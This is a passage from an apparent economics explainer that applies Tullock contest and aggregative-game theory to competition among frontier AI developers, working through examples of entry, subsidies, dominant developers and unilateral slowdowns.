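A single firm produces 20. When two firms each produce q, q = 20 − 2q, so each produces 6.67 and the total is 13.3. With three firms, q = 20 − 4q, so each produces 4 and the total is 12. The price rises from 20 to 26.7 and then to 28, because production is split among firms too small to produce cheaply. The average cost of a unit is 15 for the single firm and 27 for each of the three.

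Here Ψ is 10 − Q + 0.5q, and its derivative in the firm's own output is +0.5. If a firm produces one more unit and its rivals one fewer, the firm's marginal revenue falls by 1 but its marginal cost falls by 1.5, so it has more reason to expand. Uniform local solvability therefore fails, and Theorem 7 does not apply.

Falling marginal cost alone would not have made entry lower the total. If the cost were 30q − 0.25q², the derivative would be −0.5 and the best reply would have a slope of −2/3. One firm would produce 6.7 and two would produce a total of 8, so entry would still raise the total.

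With the stronger economies of scale, the market has other equilibria. If one firm produces 20, any other firm stays out, because it would have to sell at 20 or less while its first units cost about 30 each. One active firm producing 20 is therefore an equilibrium however many firms could enter. The equilibrium totals are 13.3 and 20 with two firms, and 12, 13.3 (with one firm idle) and 20 with three. As the number of firms rises from one to three, the smallest total falls from 20 to 13.3 and then to 12, while the largest stays at 20. Novshek's procedure stops at 20. At higher trial totals, every firm's only backward reply is zero, but at 20 an output of 20 is also a backward reply, and the outputs sum to the trial total if one firm produces 20 and the rest produce zero.

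The firms may not settle at 13.3. If they take turns revising their plans and one starts 0.1 above 6.67, the other cuts its output by 0.2, the first adds another 0.3, and so on until only one is still producing. But total output can fall even if there is only one equilibrium. Suppose the single firm faces a state-owned plant with a fixed output of t, where t is less than 10. The firm produces 20 − 2t, so total output is 20 − t, and each unit from the plant lowers the total by one.

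Acemoglu and Jensen also state Theorem 6 for the plain version of local solvability, in which the derivative only has to differ from zero. In that case they require that any best reply at the edge of a player's range have a marginal payoff of zero. In a variant of the previous example, the plant chooses an output s between 1 and 5 and has a payoff of −(s − t)², so it always produces its target t. For targets strictly between 1 and 5, neither player's best reply is at the edge of its range, and the derivatives of Ψ are 0.5 for the firm and −2 for the plant, so these conditions hold. Raising the target from 2 to 3 is a positive shock, but the firm's output falls from 16 to 14 and the total falls from 18 to 17. The plain version of the theorem thus seems to need a further condition, so it is safer to sign the total with the uniform version.

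Even when a theorem applies, its predictions about the smallest and largest equilibrium need not hold for an equilibrium in between. In the earlier example, two private firms each have a cost of 30q − 0.75q². If a government pays the first firm 1 for each unit it produces, then in the equilibrium where both are active, that firm's output falls from 6.67 to 6 and its rival's rises to 8. This does not contradict Theorem 4, because the subsidised firm's smallest equilibrium output is still zero and its largest is still 20.

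## Are efforts in a Tullock contest really strategic substitutes?

Efforts in a Tullock contest are strategic substitutes only for some developers. In the basic contest, a developer that makes less than half of total effort wants to do less when its rivals do more, but one that makes more than half wants to do more. The contest is therefore not a game of strategic substitutes, and Theorems 1 to 4 do not cover it. The theorems that rest on uniform local solvability can still show whether total effort rises or falls. Under this condition, no developer cuts its effort by as much as its rivals add.

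### The best reply rises and then falls

Write Y for the combined effort of a developer's rivals. If the developer makes an effort of x, its payoff is

V·x/(x + Y) − c·x

One more unit of effort costs c and adds V·Y/(x + Y)² to the expected value of the prize. The developer does best where the two are equal, which gives the best reply

x = √(V·Y/c) − Y

as long as Y is below V/c. If the rivals do more than that, the formula gives a negative number and the best reply is zero.

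With a prize of 100 and a unit cost of 1, the best replies are as follows.

| Rivals' effort | Best reply | Total effort | Developer's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 20 | 80% |
| 9 | 21 | 30 | 70% |
| 16 | 24 | 40 | 60% |
| 25 | 25 | 50 | 50% |
| 36 | 24 | 60 | 40% |
| 49 | 21 | 70 | 30% |
| 64 | 16 | 80 | 20% |
| 81 | 9 | 90 | 10% |
| 100 | 0 | 100 | 0% |

A developer's best reply peaks when its rivals' combined effort is V/(4c), here 25, and its own effort equals theirs. When the rivals do less, the developer contributes more than half of total effort and raises its own effort if they raise theirs, whereas when they do more, it contributes less than half and responds to an increase by cutting back.

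The gain from one more unit of effort is (V/X)·(Y/X). An extra unit from rivals lowers V/X but raises Y/X, the developer's chance of losing, which leaves more for its further effort to reduce. For a developer whose effort is 16, if rivals' effort rises from 4 to 5, Y/X grows by almost a fifth and the gain from the developer's next unit rises from 1 to 1.13. If rivals' effort rises from 64 to 65, Y/X hardly changes and the gain falls from 1 to 0.99.

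The discouragement is also fairly weak. The slope of the best reply is ½·√(V/(c·Y)) − 1, which is always greater than −½ while the developer is active. It is −0.25 for each of three equal developers and −0.44 for each of ten. The slope of −0.7 in the earlier example with a leader and two followers is more negative than any this contest can produce. Because the slope never reaches −1, the basic Tullock contest satisfies uniform local solvability.

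Acemoglu and Jensen noted that this mixture of responses also arises under formulas other than Tullock's, and Gama and Rietzke (2019) give a short argument for it in *Monotone comparative statics in games with non-monotonic best-replies*. Suppose exactly one of two developers, A and B, will win, so that if A's chance is p, B's is 1 − p. The effect of B's effort on the gain from A's next unit of effort is the cross-derivative of p with respect to the two efforts. The effect of A's effort on the gain from B's next unit is the cross-derivative of 1 − p, which has the same size but the opposite sign. So if A's effort discourages B, B's effort must encourage A, and vice versa.

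### Solving the contest by shares

The condition for a best reply also leads directly to the equilibrium. For developer i it is

V·(X − x_i)/X² = c_i

and since (X − x_i)/X is one minus developer i's share of total effort, we can rewrite it as

share of developer i = 1 − c_i·X/V

If n developers are active, their shares must sum to one, so n − X·Σ(c_i/V) = 1, and total effort is

X = (n − 1)/Σ(c_i/V)

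Three developers with unit costs of 1 and a prize of 100 therefore make a total effort of 2/0.03, or 66.7, and each contributes 22.2. If A's unit cost is 0.5 instead, total effort is 2/0.025, or 80. A's share is then 60 per cent and the other two have 20 per cent each, so the efforts are 48, 16 and 16.

The formula counts only active developers. Suppose a fourth developer, D, with a unit cost of 1.5, could join this last contest. Including D in the formula gives a total of 75 and a share for D of −12.5 per cent, which is impossible, so D stays out and the total remains 80. In general, one finds the active developers by starting with the two that have the lowest unit costs and adding others in order of cost until the next one's unit cost is at least V/X.

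A contest between two unequal developers shows what would go wrong if we treated efforts as substitutes. Developer A has a unit cost of 0.25 and B has a unit cost of 1. A's effort is 64 and B's is 16, for a total of 80. Now a subsidy lowers B's unit cost to 0.75. If Theorem 4 applied, B would do more and A would do less, offsetting part of B's increase. B does raise its effort, from 16 to 25, but A also raises its own, from 64 to 75. Total effort therefore rises by 20, more than twice B's own increase of 9.

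Cornes and Hartley (2000), in *Rentseeking by Players with Constant Absolute Risk Aversion*, call 1 − c_i·X/V, or zero if that is negative, the player's share function. It is the backward reply divided by the total. In this contest the backward reply is X − c_i·X²/V, which rises and then falls as the total grows, just as the best reply does. The share, by contrast, falls in a straight line from nearly one when the total is tiny to zero when the total is V/c_i. With two or more developers, the sum of the shares therefore starts above one and declines steadily to zero, so it equals one at exactly one total. The contest therefore has a single equilibrium, however much the developers' costs differ.

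*Asymmetric Contests with General Technologies* (Cornes and Hartley, 2001) extends the same argument to contests in which effort has diminishing returns. The share usually has no simple formula in these contests, but it still declines continuously from one, so there is still only one equilibrium. Whether developers drop out depends on how productive the first bit of effort is. If competitive strength is the square root of effort, the first bit is extremely productive, and every developer makes some effort however high its costs are. If strength is √(x + 1) − 1, where x is effort, returns also diminish, but the first bit is only moderately productive, and developers with high costs drop out. A modeller who picks the square root for convenience therefore rules out exit by assumption.

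### A theorem for general contests

Before Acemoglu and Jensen, economists needed strong assumptions about the players to determine the direction of an effect in a contest without solving it. Nti (1997), in *Comparative Statics of Contests and Rent-Seeking Games*, showed that each player spends less as the number of competitors grows and more as the value of the prize rises. This result holds for symmetric equilibria between identical players with linear costs and a concave success function (h_i, which converts effort into competitive strength). The result doesn't cover a subsidy to one developer, because the developers would then no longer be identical.

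Acemoglu and Jensen drop the requirement that players be alike. Their Proposition 3 concerns the general contest described earlier, in which H combines the players' strengths, c_i is the cost of effort and a positive R means that nobody may win. The functions h_i, H and c_i must be smooth and increasing, and H must be convex, which a plain sum of strengths satisfies. The main condition is that

h_i″(x)/h_i′(x) ≤ c_i″(x)/c_i′(x)

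at every level of effort. Each side measures how strongly a curve bends upwards relative to its slope, so the cost curve has to bend upwards at least as strongly as the success curve.

If strength is x^r and cost is x^m, the left side is (r − 1)/x and the right side is (m − 1)/x, so the condition is that r is at most m. The exponent r measures how decisive effort is. A developer that makes twice a rival's effort is twice as likely to win as that rival if r is 1, and four times as likely if r is 2. When r is 2, the condition therefore requires that doubling effort at least quadruples its cost. If cost is proportional to effort, the condition requires r to be at most 1, and Proposition 3 gives no signs when r is larger.

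The condition is easier to understand if developers choose their strength directly. A strength of y takes an effort of y^(1/r), which costs y^(m/r), and this cost rises at a constant or increasing rate exactly when r is at most m. Strength can therefore have increasing returns to effort, or the cost of effort can rise at a decreasing rate, as long as the two functions together satisfy the condition. For example, the economist Jack Hirshleifer proposed a contest in which strength is e^(kx), so that the odds depend on the difference between two players' efforts rather than their ratio. Returns to effort are increasing in this contest, but the condition still holds if cost is e^(lx) and l is at least k.

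Under these assumptions an equilibrium exists. Proposition 3 shows that positive shocks and entry raise the smallest and largest equilibrium totals, results that carry over from Theorems 6 and 7. It also shows which players do more and which do less, depending on whether a player is dominant.

These conclusions are about total strength. In the basic Tullock contest this is the same as total effort, but in other contests the two can move in opposite directions. Suppose three developers compete for a prize of 100, each with a unit cost of 1, and strength is the square root of effort. In equilibrium each makes an effort of 11.1, so total effort is 33.3 and total strength is 10. If a fourth developer enters with a unit cost of about 3.86, total strength rises to 10.8, as Proposition 3 predicts. But the first three developers each cut their effort to 10.5 and the newcomer adds only 1.2, so total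 effort falls to 32.7. Total strength still rises because the first units of effort are the most productive, so the newcomer's small effort produces a lot of strength.

### The gap at zero effort

Read literally, Proposition 3 does not cover the basic Tullock contest, because it requires payoffs to be smooth everywhere, and payoffs in the basic contest jump at the point where nobody makes any effort.

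*Existence, Uniqueness, and Comparative Statics in Contests* (Jensen, 2015) closed this gap. When the total is close to zero, each developer's backward reply is nearly the whole total, so the replies of two or more developers add up to more than the total and no equilibrium can exist there. One can therefore leave out the smallest totals and apply the earlier theorems to the rest, where payoffs are smooth.

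Ferenc Szidarovszky and Koji Okuguchi proved in 1997 that a contest has exactly one equilibrium if success functions are concave, costs are convex and somebody always wins. Jensen extends this result to contests that might have no winner, provided that the curvature condition holds and the contest simply adds up strengths. The smallest and largest equilibria are then the same, so the signs apply to the only equilibrium. Jensen doubts that uniqueness extends to contests that combine strengths through a more general function H.

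Acemoglu and Jensen list a fall in R among the positive shocks, as does Jensen. This is right for developers that have less than an even chance of winning. With three equal developers, a prize of 100 and unit costs of 1, cutting R from 7 to 0 removes a 10 per cent chance that nobody wins and raises total effort from 63 to 66.7. But R enters a developer's payoff in the same way as rivals' effort, so a fall in R makes a dominant developer want to do less. If A has a unit cost of 0.25 and B a unit cost of 2, a fall in R from 16 to 9 leads A to cut its effort from 64 to 51, and B stays out in both cases. One therefore has to check that no developer is dominant or that at least two stay active before concluding that a fall in R raises total effort. Having two active developers is enough in a contest with proportional costs and strengths.

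### Dominant developers defend their position

In the basic Tullock contest, a developer is dominant if it contributes at least half of total effort. Acemoglu and Jensen find that when entry or a positive shock raises the total, a dominant player increases its effort, while a non-dominant player that the shock does not directly affect reduces its effort. As in Theorem 8, the direction of the change is undetermined for a non-dominant player that benefits directly from the shock. If strength differs from effort, or it is possible that nobody wins, a player is dominant if its chance of winning is at least one half, as long as strengths add up.

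In the earlier contest, A, B and C have unit costs of 0.5, 1 and 1 and make efforts of 48, 16 and 16. If C's unit cost falls to 0.75, its effort rises to 29.6 and total effort rises from 80 to 88.9. B, which is not dominant, cuts its effort to 9.9, but A, which is dominant, raises its own to 49.4. This increase is too small to prevent a fall in A's share of total effort, from 60 to 56 per cent.

The rule describes small changes, and a large one can move a developer across the line. A's backward reply is X − 0.005X², which rises until total effort reaches 100 and then falls. If total effort rose from 80 to 120 and A's own cost stayed the same, A's effort would be 48 both before and after the change.

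Dixit (1987), in *Strategic Behavior in Contests*, found that in a contest between two unequal players, the favourite would commit to more effort than it makes when both choose simultaneously, and the underdog would commit to less. The favourite's extra effort discourages the underdog, while the underdog's lower effort leads the favourite to reduce its own. Kirkegaard (2024), in *Log-Supermodular Contests*, finds qualitatively similar incentives when all players have the same technology, in a large family of contests that includes both a standard foundation for the Tullock contest and the usual rank-order tournament.

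### When "substitutes" is a fair description

If three or more developers are equal, each makes at most a third of total effort, and each wants to do less when the others do more. Gama and Rietzke prove a version of this without assuming smooth payoffs or the curvature condition. In any contest between three or more identical players whose chances are proportional to their strengths, a symmetric equilibrium, where all make the same effort, must lie where a player's best reply falls as the others' effort rises. They use this to show that the symmetric equilibrium is unique and that each player's effort stays the same or falls as the number of players grows.

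Two equal developers are a borderline case. In the running example, each makes an effort of 25, and a developer's best reply peaks when its rival's effort is 25. If one moves to 24 or 26, the other's best reply falls only to 24.99, so for small changes their efforts are neither substitutes nor complements.

The developers do not have to be exactly equal. With proportional costs and strengths, the share formula implies that nobody is dominant as long as the lowest unit cost, divided by the average unit cost of the other active developers, is greater than

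(n − 1)/(2n − 3)

This ratio is 0.67 for three developers, 0.6 for four and 0.53 for ten. In a three-way race, a developer with costs a third below its rivals' average makes half of total effort, and its rivals' efforts no longer discourage it. In a ten-way race, its costs would have to be about 47 per cent below its rivals' average for the same to be true.

When a change raises total effort, a developer that starts with less than half of the total and is not directly affected cuts its effort, however large the change is. Shares fall as the total grows, so it is enough to check them beforehand. That check is not enough when total effort falls, because a developer's share can then rise above half. Suppose that A, B and C have unit costs of 0.8, 1 and 1. Total effort is 71.4, and A makes 43 per cent of it. If C leaves, the total falls to 55.6 and A's share rises to 56 per cent. B raises its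 effort from 20.4 to 24.7, as expected when efforts are substitutes. A's effort barely changes, going from 30.6 to 30.9, because A has less reason to push further with only B left to beat.

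## What happens to total effort when another developer enters?

Theorem 7 implies that a developer that enters a basic Tullock contest and makes any effort raises total effort, whatever the developers' costs are. The incumbents usually reduce their effort, and some may leave the race. This result assumes that nothing else about the contest changes. Entry can affect total effort differently if the highest effort always wins or if developers can copy one another. Over longer periods, total effort may depend less on the incumbents than on the cost of entry.

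### What a newcomer adds and what incumbents take away

In the running example, the prize is worth 100 and each developer pays 1 per unit of effort. With n developers, total effort is 100·(n − 1)/n.

| Developers | Effort of each | Total effort | Rise in total from the latest entry | Payoff of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 50 | – | 25 |
| 3 | 22.2 | 66.7 | 16.7 | 11.1 |
| 4 | 18.75 | 75 | 8.3 | 6.25 |
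| 5 | 16 | 80 | 5 | 4 |
| 6 | 13.9 | 83.3 | 3.3 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 9 | 90 | 1.1 | 1 |

When the fourth developer enters, its effort is 18.75. The three incumbents together cut theirs from 66.7 to 56.25, which offsets 10.4 of the newcomer's effort, so total effort rises by 8.3. The incumbents cannot offset all of it, because total effort would then be back at 66.7, where each incumbent's backward reply is still 22.2, and none of them would have had a reason to cut.

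Each further entrant adds less to total effort than the one before. The third developer raises the total by as much as the fourth, fifth and sixth together. This is partly because a newcomer makes less effort when there are more incumbents, and partly because the incumbents offset a larger share of that effort. Two incumbents offset 25 per cent of it, three offset 56 per cent and nine offset 88 per cent.

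Total effort X never exceeds V/c, which is 100 here. At that point, one more unit of effort would bring even a very small developer no more than V/X, which equals what that unit costs. *Dissipation in Rent-Seeking Contests with Entry Costs* (Cornes and Hartley, 2002) gives a broader argument that does not depend on the Tullock formula. Anyone can spend nothing and get nothing, so nobody accepts a negative payoff in equilibrium. The payoffs therefore sum to at least zero, so the contestants' combined spending cannot exceed the value of the prize.

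Dominant incumbents do not cut back, however. In the earlier contest between A and B, whose unit costs are 0.25 and 1, when a third developer with a unit cost of 1 enters, B's effort falls from 16 to 9.9 but A's rises from 64 to 69.1. Their combined effort still falls, from 80 to 79. With proportional costs and strengths, entry always lowers the incumbents' combined effort if at least two of them remain active. But if the newcomer's unit cost is 0.6, B leaves and A raises its effort to 83, so the incumbents' combined effort rises from 80 to 83. Theorem 3 would rule out that increase if efforts were strategic substitutes.

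### Entry that drives a developer out

Suppose three developers have unit costs of 1, 1 and 1.8. Total effort is 52.6, of which the weak developer contributes only 2.8. If a fourth developer enters with a unit cost of 1, the weak developer leaves, the other three contribute 22.2 each, and total effort rises to 66.7. Counting active developers would not reveal this change, because there are three both before and after entry.

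A developer stays active only if

c_i·X < V

where X is total effort in equilibrium. The first unit of effort by a developer that is doing nothing gives it a chance of about 1/X of winning, worth V/X, and it costs c_i. Cornes and Hartley call the total at which a contestant gives up its dropout value. For the weak developer this is 100/1.8, or 55.6, which lies between the old total and the new one.

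The weak developer's exit cannot reverse the rise in total effort from 52.6, because that developer stays out only if the total is at least 55.6.

The same condition determines whether an entrant changes total effort. Suppose three incumbents each have a unit cost of 1 and total effort is 66.7. An entrant with a unit cost of 1.5 or more will make no effort. One with a unit cost of 1.4 will make an effort of 3.1, and the total will rise by only 1.5. If its unit cost is 0.5, it will make an effort of 49, and the total will rise by 19.

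### Free entry

So far the number of potential developers has been fixed. Now anyone can enter by paying an entry cost, which might cover a first data centre and the recruitment of a research team, in addition to the cost of effort. Cornes and Hartley model entry as a sequence in which each potential contestant sees how many others have already paid and decides whether to join them. Everyone who entered then competes. When contestants are alike, they keep entering as long as the next one can expect to recover its entry cost.

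In the running example, if the entry cost is 4, five developers enter and their total effort is 80. Each earns 4 from the contest and so just breaks even. A sixth would earn 2.8, which is less than the entry cost.

This total does not depend on who the incumbents are. A developer whose share of total effort is s earns V·s² before paying the entry cost, and its share is 1 − c·X/V. Its payoff therefore depends on its rivals only through total effort. If the entry cost is K, the last entrant breaks even when

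X = (V/c)·(1 − √(K/V))

where c is the entrant's own unit cost. With the numbers above, X is 100·(1 − 0.2), or 80. The incumbents' costs do not appear in the formula.

Suppose one of the five developers halves its unit cost. If the other four stayed, total effort would rise to 88.9 and each of the four would earn 1.2, less than the entry cost of 4. If one of them left, the other three would earn 2.0 each, still too little. If two leave, the remaining two earn 4 each and break even. The developer with the lower cost then makes an effort of 48 and the other two make 16 each, as before, so total effort is again 80, but with three developers instead of five. All of the gain goes to the developer with the lower cost, whose payoff after the entry cost rises from 0 to 32.

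Anderson, Erkal and Piccinin (2013) proved this neutrality result in *Aggregate Oligopoly Games with Entry* for a broad class of aggregative games, including the Tullock contest. They assume that players are worse off when their rivals do more and that no player cuts its action by as much as its rivals add. Entrants of the same type must also be active both before and after the change. Under these conditions, a change that affects only some incumbents does not change the aggregate. Unaffected incumbents keep their old actions, and the number of entrants adjusts to make up the difference.

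This result holds whether actions are strategic substitutes or complements. With free entry, the break-even condition determines the total, and each developer's backward reply to that total determines its effort. In *Aggregative Games and Oligopoly Theory* (2019), the published version of their work, Anderson and colleagues replace the break-even entrants with a fringe of firms that are each too small to affect the total, and the neutrality result still holds.

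Entry can reverse a merger's effect on total effort. If two of the five developers merge and run a single project, total effort at first falls from 80 to 75. The remaining four then earn 6.25 each, which attracts a fifth developer, and total effort returns to 80. Anderson and colleagues similarly conclude that when some firms cooperate in a research joint venture, more firms enter the race and the long-run rate of innovation stays the same.

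Changes that affect the marginal entrant alter total effort. Raising the entry cost from 4 to 6.25, for example through a licence fee, reduces the number of developers to four and total effort to 75. A larger prize raises total effort more with free entry than without it. If V rises from 100 to 144, five developers would exert a total effort of 115.2, but a sixth can now break even, and its entry raises the total to 120.

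### When free entry does not fix the total

The calculation with an entry cost of 4 works out exactly because five developers happen to break even. If the entry cost is 5, four developers enter and each makes a profit of 1.25, while a fifth would lose money. Total effort is 75. If one developer's unit cost falls to 0.9, nobody leaves and total effort rises to 76.9. If its unit cost falls to 0.5 instead, two of its three rivals leave, because if only one left, the other two would each earn 4, which is less than the entry cost. Total effort then falls to 66.7, whereas it would have risen if the number of developers had been fixed.

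Anderson and colleagues' main results ignore the requirement that the number of firms be a whole number, and they derive bounds on its effect separately. One firm more or less makes little difference to the total in an industry with dozens of firms, but with four developers it can outweigh the effect of the original shock.

Neutrality also fails if potential entrants differ. Anderson and colleagues find that a fall in one firm's costs then raises the aggregate. With an entry cost of 4, a developer with a unit cost of 1.1 breaks even when total effort is 72.7, while one with a unit cost of 1 breaks even at 80. When one incumbent gains an advantage, the developers with the highest costs tend to leave first, and those that remain can break even at a higher total.

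Developers also cannot recover an entry cost they have already paid. In the example where one of five developers halves its unit cost, the other four each earn 1.2 from staying and nothing from leaving, so they would stay. Total effort would remain at 88.9 until they had to pay again, perhaps for a new generation of data centres. The neutrality result is a comparison of two equilibria in which every developer has yet to decide whether to pay, so it can't be used to predict how long the move from one to the other takes.

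If one developer can commit to an effort level before the others decide whether to enter, there may be no marginal entrant left. Anderson and colleagues show that such a leader takes a larger action than it otherwise would and displaces some of the entrants, but the total doesn't change as long as other entrants remain. In the running example, with an entry cost of 4, a single rival can at best break even if the leader commits to an effort of 64. If that rival stays out, total effort is 64 instead of 80.

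Finally, adding potential entrants does not always raise total effort. Fu and co-authors study contests in which entry is costly and random, and find that an organiser who wants higher bids should generally exclude some potential bidders. Suppose entry costs 11 in the running example. With three potential developers, all of them enter, since each earns 11.1, and total effort is 66.7. With four deciding simultaneously, each would earn only 6.25 if all entered, so in the symmetric equilibrium each enters with a probability of about 79 per cent. Sometimes all four enter and total effort is higher, but sometimes only one or two do. Expected total effort is about 65, slightly less than with three.

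Some developers may also enter because they misjudge their chances. Santos-Pinto and Sekeris (2025), in *Overconfidence in Tullock Contests*, consider players who overestimate how much their own effort affects the outcome. More overconfidence always leads to more entrants. When the number of players is fixed, more overconfidence raises effort if overconfidence is low relative to that number, but lowers effort if overconfidence is high.

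### Which case describes frontier AI?

Over a year or two, the case with a fixed number of developers is probably the better guide. A new frontier developer needs a large computing cluster, enough electricity to run it and researchers who have trained frontier systems before, and assembling these takes time even with ample money. If one developer gains an advantage in the meantime, others will not enter or exit quickly enough to keep total effort constant.

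Free entry is more plausible over a longer period, but its strict form still seems unlikely to fit. It would require a supply of potential developers with similar costs, the last of which expects only to break even. Frontier developers are few and differ considerably. Some have their own chips or a profitable parent company, and a state project may have goals that do not depend on breaking even. So the examples with whole numbers and unequal entrants are more relevant here than exact neutrality. They suggest that entry and exit will offset part of a shock's effect on total effort, but may also more than offset it.

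The entry cost K may depend on the race. A new frontier developer has to catch up with what the incumbents have already built, so more effort by incumbents can make entry more expensive. *Entry games and free entry equilibria* (2019), a survey of the theory, discusses markets in which sunk costs are endogenous in this way and concentration persists as a result. Helping an incumbent could then deter more entrants than the simple model predicts, because K would rise with the incumbent's effort.

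A race among a few developers can still use a lot of resources. In the basic contest, four equal developers spend 75 per cent of the prize's value on effort. Cornes and Hartley calculate that if an entry cost is what limits their number to four, effort and entry costs together use up at least 91 per cent of the prize's value. In an AI race, some of what the model counts as an entry cost, such as the first large cluster, also advances capability, but total effort as defined here would not include it.

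Entry may also make effort more expensive for everyone, since developers compete for the same chips and staff. When a fourth developer joins three equal ones, total effort rises from 66.7 to 75 if unit costs stay the same. If the newcomer's demand raises every developer's unit cost by 12.5 per cent, total effort does not rise. With four incumbents, a 6.7 per cent increase cancels the effect of a fifth developer. Total spending rises from 66.7 to 75 when the fourth developer enters, whether or not unit costs change, so someone looking at budgets could think the race had sped up when developers were only paying more for the same chips. The increase in unit costs would be largest when chip production cannot expand quickly.

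Much of what people describe as entry into AI is by companies that train smaller models or adapt existing ones for particular customers. They are not trying to be first to build a highly capable system, so their spending is not part of X, and their number is a poor guide to total effort in the race. These companies can still affect the race by taking customers from frontier developers. If that reduced the value of the prize from 100 to 90, three frontier developers would cut their total effort from 66.7 to 60.

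A follower may also compete for the prize itself, but at a higher cost than the leaders. In the earlier example, a newcomer with a unit cost of 1.4 raised total effort from 66.7 to 68.2. If it later lowers its unit cost to 1, matching the three incumbents, the total rises to 75. Most of the increase therefore comes when the follower catches up with the leaders, which may be years after it was founded.

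## What happens when one developer gains an advantage, or slows down on its own?

In the basic Tullock contest with a fixed number of developers, total effort rises when one developer gains an advantage and falls when one slows down. Rivals that are not dominant offset part of the change, and the more of them there are, the more they offset in total. A dominant rival instead speeds up when a competitor gains an advantage and slows down when a competitor slows down.

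### An advantage for one developer

Suppose three equal developers compete for a prize of 100, each with a unit cost of 1. Developer 1 then finds a training method that halves its unit cost. Later, developer 2 cuts its own to 0.8.

| Unit costs | Developer 1 | Developer 2 | Developer 3 | Total effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 and 1 | 22.2 | 22.2 | 22.2 | 66.7 |
| 0.5, 1 and 1 | 48 | 16 | 16 | 80 |
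| 0.5, 0.8 and 1 | 49.1 | 26.5 | 11.3 | 87 |

When developer 1 gains its advantage, it raises its effort by 25.8 and its rivals together cut theirs by 12.4, offsetting 48 per cent of the increase. When developer 2 later improves, the leader, which is dominant, raises its effort and the laggard reduces its own. The leader's payoff still falls from 36 to 32.

In the basic contest, a developer that is not dominant always increases its effort when its own costs fall, though Theorem 8 alone does not settle this. As developer i's unit cost falls, its effort rises at a rate proportional to n − 2 + 2s, where n is the number of active developers and s is developer i's share of total effort. This expression is positive whenever at least two developers are active.

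A developer that comes to value the prize more responds in the same way, because its effort depends only on its unit cost divided by the value it puts on the prize. If a state project comes to value the prize twice as much, it behaves as if its unit cost had halved.

Total effort depends on the sum of the active developers' unit costs, so a given per-unit subsidy raises it equally whichever developer receives the money, as long as nobody drops out. Suppose three developers have unit costs of 0.5, 1 and 1, and a government offers one of them 0.2 per unit. Total effort rises from 80 to 87 whether the subsidy goes to developer 1 or developer 2. Developer 1 would exert 64.3 units of effort and collect 12.9, while developer 2 would exert 26.5 units and collect 5.3. Subsidising developer 2 therefore raises total effort just as much for less than half the money. It also leaves developer 1, the leader,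 with 57 per cent of total effort, compared with 74 per cent if developer 1 receives the subsidy.

### A slowdown by one developer

A developer that slows down on its own is not playing its best reply, so one can treat its effort as fixed and let the others respond. The total then falls. This follows from the proof of Theorem 7, in which Acemoglu and Jensen treat an entrant as a player with a fixed action and show that the total rises with that action.

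The size of the effect depends on the slope of a rival's backward reply, X − cX²/V. That slope is 1 − 2cX/V. The rival's share of total effort is 1 − cX/V, so the slope equals twice that share minus one. With n equal developers, each has a share of 1/n, so the slope is −(n − 2)/n.

Suppose one developer cuts its effort by a small unit and total effort changes by D. Each of the n − 1 rivals then changes its effort by −D·(n − 2)/n, so

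D = −1 − D·(n − 1)(n − 2)/n

and total effort falls by

1/(1 + (n − 1)(n − 2)/n)

| Equal developers | Fall in total from a small cut of 1 | Share of a small cut that rivals offset | Share of a complete pause that rivals offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | None (the rival almost stops too) |
| 3 | 0.6 | 40% | 25% |
| 4 | 0.4 | 60% | 56% |
| 5 | 0.29 | 71% | 69% |
| 10 | 0.12 | 88% | 88% |

These are calculations from the basic contest, not measurements of how AI developers behave.

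The offset grows with the number of developers, mainly because more rivals respond. When one developer cuts its effort by 1, each rival adds 0.2 in a race of three or four developers and 0.18 in a race of five. A rival in a more crowded race has a steeper best reply, but the other rivals also fill part of the gap, which leaves it less to fill. As with entry, the offset never reaches 100 per cent.

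With three developers, rivals offset a smaller share of a cut in effort when the cut is larger. If one developer halves its effort, the other two offset 34 per cent of the cut, and if it stops altogether they offset only 25 per cent. As total effort falls, the other two developers' shares of it rise towards one half, and a developer with a one-half share does not respond to small changes in its rivals' effort.

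If one of two equal developers stops completely, the other is certain to win with a trivial effort, so total effort falls from 50 to almost nothing. This happens only because the basic contest always has a winner, however little anyone does. If R, the constant that allows for nobody winning, is 7 instead of zero, two equal developers each make an effort of 24.6. If one stops, the other reduces its effort only to 19.5.

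### Who slows down matters

If developers have different costs, a small cut of 1 by a developer with share s lowers total effort by

1/(n − 2 + 2s)

as long as the same developers stay active. The fall is larger when the developer that slows down is smaller. In the race with efforts of 48, 16 and 16, a cut of 1 by developer 1 lowers the total by 0.45. A cut of 1 by developer 3 lowers it by 0.71, because developer 2 adds 0.43 but developer 1 cuts its effort by 0.14. When developer 3 eases off, developer 1's chance of losing falls, so its last unit of effort is no longer worth what it costs. The leader can of course make a much larger cut, since it has more effort to give up.

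With only two developers, the dominant one can respond to the other's cut in effort with a larger cut of its own. In the earlier contest between A and B, unit costs are 0.25 and 1, and efforts are 64 and 16. If B cuts its effort to 9 and A knows this, A cuts its own to 51, and total effort falls from 80 to 60. B's payoff rises from 4 to 6 and A's from 64 to 72. Dixit found that this gives an underdog an incentive to commit to less effort. The incentive depends on A seeing B's commitment and believing it.

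Equal developers have no such incentive. If one of three halves its effort, its payoff falls from 11.1 to 7.6, while each rival's rises to 16.5. This is a reason to expect few unilateral slowdowns, even though they would reduce total effort.

The leader can have more reason to pause in models that include a shared danger. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), two states choose between racing to superintelligence and pausing, and racing can end in a catastrophe whose harm outweighs the value of winning. The frontrunner's lead may allow it to pause, while the laggard is tempted to cut corners to catch up. In the Tullock contest, the leader's only danger is losing the prize, so it lacks this reason to pause.

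### When rivals slow down too

Rivals may also slow down even when they are not dominant in the Tullock sense. In the model in Gan (2026), *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, each developer chooses what share of its computing power to devote to capability research, and this choice determines when it reaches an advanced level of AI. Each month of head start over a rival multiplies a developer's odds of winning the prize against that rival by a fixed factor. Each developer also has a stake that it keeps whether or not it wins, but a catastrophe caused by any developer destroys the prize and everyone's stake.

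In Gan's baseline, three equal developers each spend 50 per cent of their computing power on research. If one cuts its share to 10 per cent, the other two reduce theirs to 46 per cent. If it cuts its share to 0.06 per cent, they reduce theirs to 35 per cent. The rivals therefore add to the slowdown instead of offsetting part of it.

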